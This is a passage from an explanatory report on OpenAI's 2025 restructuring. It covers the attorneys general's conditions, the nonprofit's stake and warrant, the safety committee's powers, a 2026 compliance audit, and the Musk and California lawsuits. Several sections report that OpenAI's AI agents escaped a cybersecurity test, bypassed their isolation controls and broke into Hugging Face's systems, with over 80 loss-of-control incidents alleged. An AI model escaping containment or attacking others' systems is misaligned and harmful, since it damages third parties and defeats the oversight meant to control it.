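- The certificate could set up another form of oversight, at least as independent and robust as that of the attorneys general.

Delaware lets a company put almost any rule about its directors' powers in its certificate of incorporation, provided the rule does not conflict with state law. The group did not discuss whether a duty to put the mission first in everything would conflict with the PBC statute, which requires directors to balance the mission with other interests. In October the attorneys general obtained a narrower rule, under which directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

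The update leaves aside the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI, although the group warned that giving these up could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. This was a sensible choice of priorities, because OpenAI could accept every proposal in the update and still offer investors ordinary shares.

### OpenAI's legal defence

OpenAI's lawyers set out its legal position in their May 15 letter to Bonta. They were responding to the April 9 petition rather than *Not For Private Gain*, but they answered one of the questions in the group's update. They wrote that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission, sell the company or transfer control.

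Whitmer welcomed the power to hire and fire directors but called it "a far cry from the direct control of the LLC". The lawyers confirmed the first part of his group's argument when they wrote that the PBC's directors must balance the mission against other interests. But they thought the nonprofit's control would be enough to keep the company faithful to its mission.

Most of the letter deals with the petitioners' demands. The lawyers argued that the nonprofit was not converting into a company or selling control of one, so nobody had to put a price on control and Musk's bid was irrelevant. They also rejected the comparison with the health providers of the 1990s, because California had acted against them under a law specific to health facilities.

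They then accused the petitioners of wrongly claiming that OpenAI's plan would end nonprofit control. That was unfair, because the petitioners wrote on April 9 and OpenAI did not change its December plan until May 5.

The petitioners had also accused OpenAI of having already broken the law by diverting charitable assets and violating the terms of its tax exemption. The lawyers replied that the charity's main assets were its stakes in the subsidiary, which it still held, and that it had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019. On tax, they argued that a charity may pursue its purpose through a business that also makes money for investors and employees, as long as the charity stays in control. They cited the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison is imperfect because the foundation owns all of that company, while OpenAI's nonprofit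 would share ownership with investors.

These are reasonable answers to the claim that OpenAI had already given its assets away. But the defence of the new plan depends on the nonprofit having real control, which Hedley's group had questioned three days earlier.

The lawyers also wrote that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Hedley's group, which the lawyers had not named, responded that none of its signatories worked for an OpenAI competitor and that it had received no money from competitors, including Musk.

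### Would the nonprofit really be in control?

Several legal scholars who had not signed the letter had similar doubts. Chan Loui told ProMarket that a nonprofit with a minority of the shares would need "outsize voting rights" on how the company developed AI, and she wanted to know how its board would stay informed about the technology. Her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz asked in Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) how the nonprofit's purpose could control the company if the nonprofit did little more than appoint people. Ellen Aprill, also at UCLA, worried less about the rules than about whether the board would do its duty, because "money is very enticing".

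Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, was less worried about the new plan. On the podcast with Hedley, he said that legal defaults "don't matter much" in a private company, because investors and founders write their own terms. He doubted that investors wanted OpenAI to abandon its mission, arguing that safety is often good business and that a company with more capital might build AGI in a way that benefits everyone. He also argued that investors and Altman will have a lot of power under any structure, because OpenAI depends on them so heavily.

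Hedley agreed that the interests of investors and the public often overlap, but he was concerned about the cases where they don't, because the old structure required OpenAI to put the public first in those cases and the new one would not. Weiss was right that OpenAI could write better terms than the defaults, but in May it had not promised that the PBC's certificate would put the mission first. His point about informal power is harder to answer. Public Citizen had made much the same point about Altman's return, though it concluded that the nonprofit should be dissolved.

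The two camps of critics did agree that summer that OpenAI should be more transparent about the restructuring. On August 4, the letter's lead authors, the California coalition and a watchdog group called The Midas Project published a joint letter demanding this. According to Encode (2025), more than 100 people and organisations signed it, including Hinton, Lessig and the actor Stephen Fry.

They still disagreed about the remedy. In September, after OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth about $100 billion, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the attorneys general to reject the plan "categorically". Public Citizen called the nonprofit a "rubber stamp" for the company and asked the attorneys general to transfer the nonprofit's assets, including its controlling interest in OpenAI, to independent charities. That would have met Hedley's objection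 to selling control, because a charity would still have held control.

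## What did the attorneys general secure, and has it held?

Bonta and Jennings allowed the restructuring, with conditions. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated October 27, 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the deal immediately. The LLC became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The two documents set about 20 conditions, most of which appear in both.

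### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's memorandum confirms that the nonprofit has the powers over the PBC's directors, mission and sale that OpenAI's lawyers described in May. The nonprofit keeps these powers for as long as it holds special shares, called Class N. In most cases, the PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue new shares that carry a vote on directors.

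Other shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Hedley et al., 2025) points out that the PBC's certificate of incorporation allows this by a two-thirds vote, for at most a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit owned 26% of the ordinary shares when the deal closed, so removing a director against its wishes would take the votes of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. That would be hard for investors to arrange, but it gets easier whenever the company issues new shares that reduce the nonprofit's percentage.

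The most important concession requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The ordinary PBC balancing rule applies to everything else, including lobbying.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. It can order safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds for release. The PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The scope of that right is unclear. The memorandum refers to earlier practice and to a September 2024 board resolution, and a year later OpenAI had published neither the resolution nor the contract. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board but can attend every PBC board meeting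 as an observer.

OpenAI also promised that within a year one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and that the PBC would report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or weaker Class N rights. Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review such a change, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would probably have to go to court to stop it.

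### Which safeguards survived?

The six safeguards in the April letter fared as follows:

| Safeguard | After October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The mission ranks above profit | Narrowed to safety and security decisions |
| Leaders owe the mission a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Narrowed to the nonprofit's directors and the terms of the agreements |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit gets the rest | Lost, with shares and a warrant in its place |
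| Independent directors hold a majority on the board | Kept, but the PBC's board decides who is independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost |
| OpenAI keeps its stop-and-assist commitment | Kept in the Charter, but not in the PBC's certificate |

Not For Private Gain called this "a substantial improvement" over the December 2024 plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission.

The entry on stop-and-assist overstates what the attorneys general secured. California's memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC will use. Hedley's group acknowledged that the Charter's promise to stop competing would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation. A lawyer in Jennings's office nevertheless counted the Charter among the key concessions.

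OpenAI gave up more on AGI. Its old contract with Microsoft excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have decided not to commercialise AGI if that was best for humanity. The new contract does not exclude it. The group was disappointed but accepted that nonprofit governance of AGI would be hard to combine with a stock exchange listing.

The effect on public oversight is harder to judge. The attorneys general have less say over most commercial decisions, but they now have specific written terms to enforce and regular meetings with directors and executives. Hedley's group thought this arrangement could increase oversight in practice.

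The group worried more about who would use the nonprofit's powers. When the deal closed, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so most of the people who could fire a PBC director would be judging themselves or their colleagues. The group wrote that the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if these directors were loyal mainly to the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance".

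### What did the nonprofit get for the profit caps?

In January 2025, press reports put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation, $157 billion, and 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which it was reportedly raising money. The final stake was 26%, worth about $130 billion, which implies a company value of $500 billion. The nonprofit's percentage grew between 1.4-fold and threefold, depending on which earlier valuation is used, and the rest of the increase in the stake's dollar value came from OpenAI's higher valuation.

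The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. According to OpenAI, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the further the price exceeds that level. The price would have to grow by an average of about 16.6% a year, and OpenAI would then be worth over $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would get.

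If profits exceed the old caps, the nonprofit is probably worse off than under the old structure, because it gets 26 cents of each further dollar, plus whatever the warrant adds, instead of the whole dollar. But it is much better off if OpenAI does only moderately well, because its ordinary stake in the LLC was reportedly about 2%.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. The attorneys general evidently disagreed. Bonta's memorandum relied on the deal being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse it. Outsiders can't check either view without knowing the caps and the terms of the warrant.

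Hedley's group feared that the warrant would reward speed. They described the target as a tenfold rise *within* 15 years. On that reading, delaying a risky model could slow growth enough to miss the target. That would lose money for the nonprofit, whose committee can order such a delay.

OpenAI's wording makes the fear less pressing. If only the share price at the end of the 15 years counts, a delay of a few months in 2026 would cost the nonprofit little unless it permanently weakened the company, though directors who believe they are in a race may think it would. The mission-only rule should keep directors from considering shareholders' gains in safety decisions. But the nonprofit is itself a shareholder, and its directors could persuade themselves that more money for the nonprofit serves the mission.

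The stake has since gained value. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that if all of that money bought new shares, the nonprofit's share fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. The same month, the nonprofit announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is roughly half a percent of its stake, while a private foundation would have to spend 5%.

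### Has the safety committee used its powers?

Kolter testified about this in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the SSC had twice formally requested model delays, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said the committee had met no pushback.

This is the best public evidence that the committee is more than a formality. It is less clear that the October agreements led to the delays, because the public does not know when or why the committee requested them. The committee already had its authority in September 2024, so the requests may have come before the restructuring.

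In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The agents ran on experimental models, so the committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes that led up to the attack. OpenAI did say the committee would oversee its investigation.

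The committee's discretion matters more because OpenAI's written rules were out of date. Its Preparedness Framework sets the risk thresholds for releasing a model and calls for a review at least once a year, but in September 2026 the published version still dated from April 2025. By then OpenAI had classed its unreleased Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities, without first adding the safeguards that the framework was supposed to specify for such models. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework, and it paused some of Astra's training and testing while it moved the work to more secure systems.

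The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the PBC. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so his remarks may be weaker evidence of neglect than the group thought.

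### The September 2026 audit

Whitmer, Dong and Calvin, with two new co-authors, compared 20 of OpenAI's commitments with what was publicly known in September 2026. They judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, where they found no sign of a breach but usually little evidence of compliance. They listed three as potential breaches, one as partly met and one as uncertain. OpenAI still had time to meet the remaining two.

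Four of the five confirmed commitments, such as keeping the headquarters in California and leaving the mission unchanged, are mostly formal. Whitmer and his co-authors relied on Kolter's testimony to confirm the fifth, the SSC's power to require safety measures.

None of the three potential breaches would be easy to prove:

- **Mission-only safety decisions.** The audit cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. But the rule limits what directors may consider, and an accident can come from carelessness without anyone having weighed shareholders' profits. Board minutes might settle the question, but the public doesn't have them.
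- **Resources for the nonprofit.** The nonprofit had no chief executive and no known oversight staff. Under the memorandum, the PBC must supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. If that board asks for little, the PBC can arguably supply little without breaking its promise.
- **Independent directors.** Six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. But only Altman was an employee, and the PBC's board has the authority to decide whether the other ties matter.

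The last two cases show weak drafting more clearly than they show a breach.

OpenAI soon dealt with one of the pending commitments. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano had joined its board and the SSC, and would be only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human interests, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. Hedley's group had asked in November 2025 for a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise, and Christiano is a strong choice by that standard.

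It is less clear that Christiano meets California's exact wording. The memorandum requires one "current" nonprofit director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count. Delaware's summary of its own condition does not include the word "current". Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card*, published around the agreement's first anniversary, accepted that his appointment met the requirement, but it objected that nine of the 11 directors still sat on both boards.

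The other pending commitment was the PBC's first yearly report. Whitmer and his co-authors expected it around late October 2026 and wanted it to explain what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision and what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December. The memorandum requires one "at least annually" without setting a date, but more than a year has passed since the restructuring, so OpenAI is probably late.

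### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It focuses on the Hugging Face attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

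Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the October 2025 agreements. These laws probably suit the facts better, because he can argue from OpenAI's conduct and public statements without proving what its directors had in mind. They also apply directly to the PBC. Bonta could have sued an AI company with no nonprofit on the same grounds, so the suit is little evidence that nonprofit control protects the public.

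One allegation in the complaint bears on the agreements. OpenAI had promised Bonta's office regular meetings and "timely information about its operations". The complaint accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation and answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the meetings have not given Bonta the information he needs to supervise OpenAI.

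Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices. He also wants restitution, any profits from the practices, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Suing the nonprofit is awkward for him because he is also responsible for protecting its assets, and any money he wins from it would reduce them.

Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, asked OpenAI for comment but had no reply to report on the day of the filing. In an account of the attack given in August, before the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. It promised more isolated testing, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

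### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk had asked a federal court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

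The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder. The court therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust in their dealings with Musk, or whether they had broken it. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that his appeal would be difficult, because the time limit was a factual question and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

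### Would nonprofit control survive a share listing?

The verdict removed one obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. On the day the restructuring closed, Altman had called a listing "the most likely path", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. In August, its finance chief told employees it would be public in 2027 or sooner.

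A stock market listing would not in itself end the nonprofit's control, because the Class N shares carry the power to appoint directors. It could also help people who want to enforce the mission, because the minimum stake needed for a shareholder suit over the directors' balancing duty would fall from about $17 billion, at the March 2026 valuation, to $2 million.

But the memorandum leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up control by relinquishing the Class N shares, and the board can also approve new shares that vote on directors. Nine of the 11 people making that decision would also be directors of the PBC, whose investors might pay more for a company that no charity controls. Whitmer and his co-authors asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would remain in force after a public listing.
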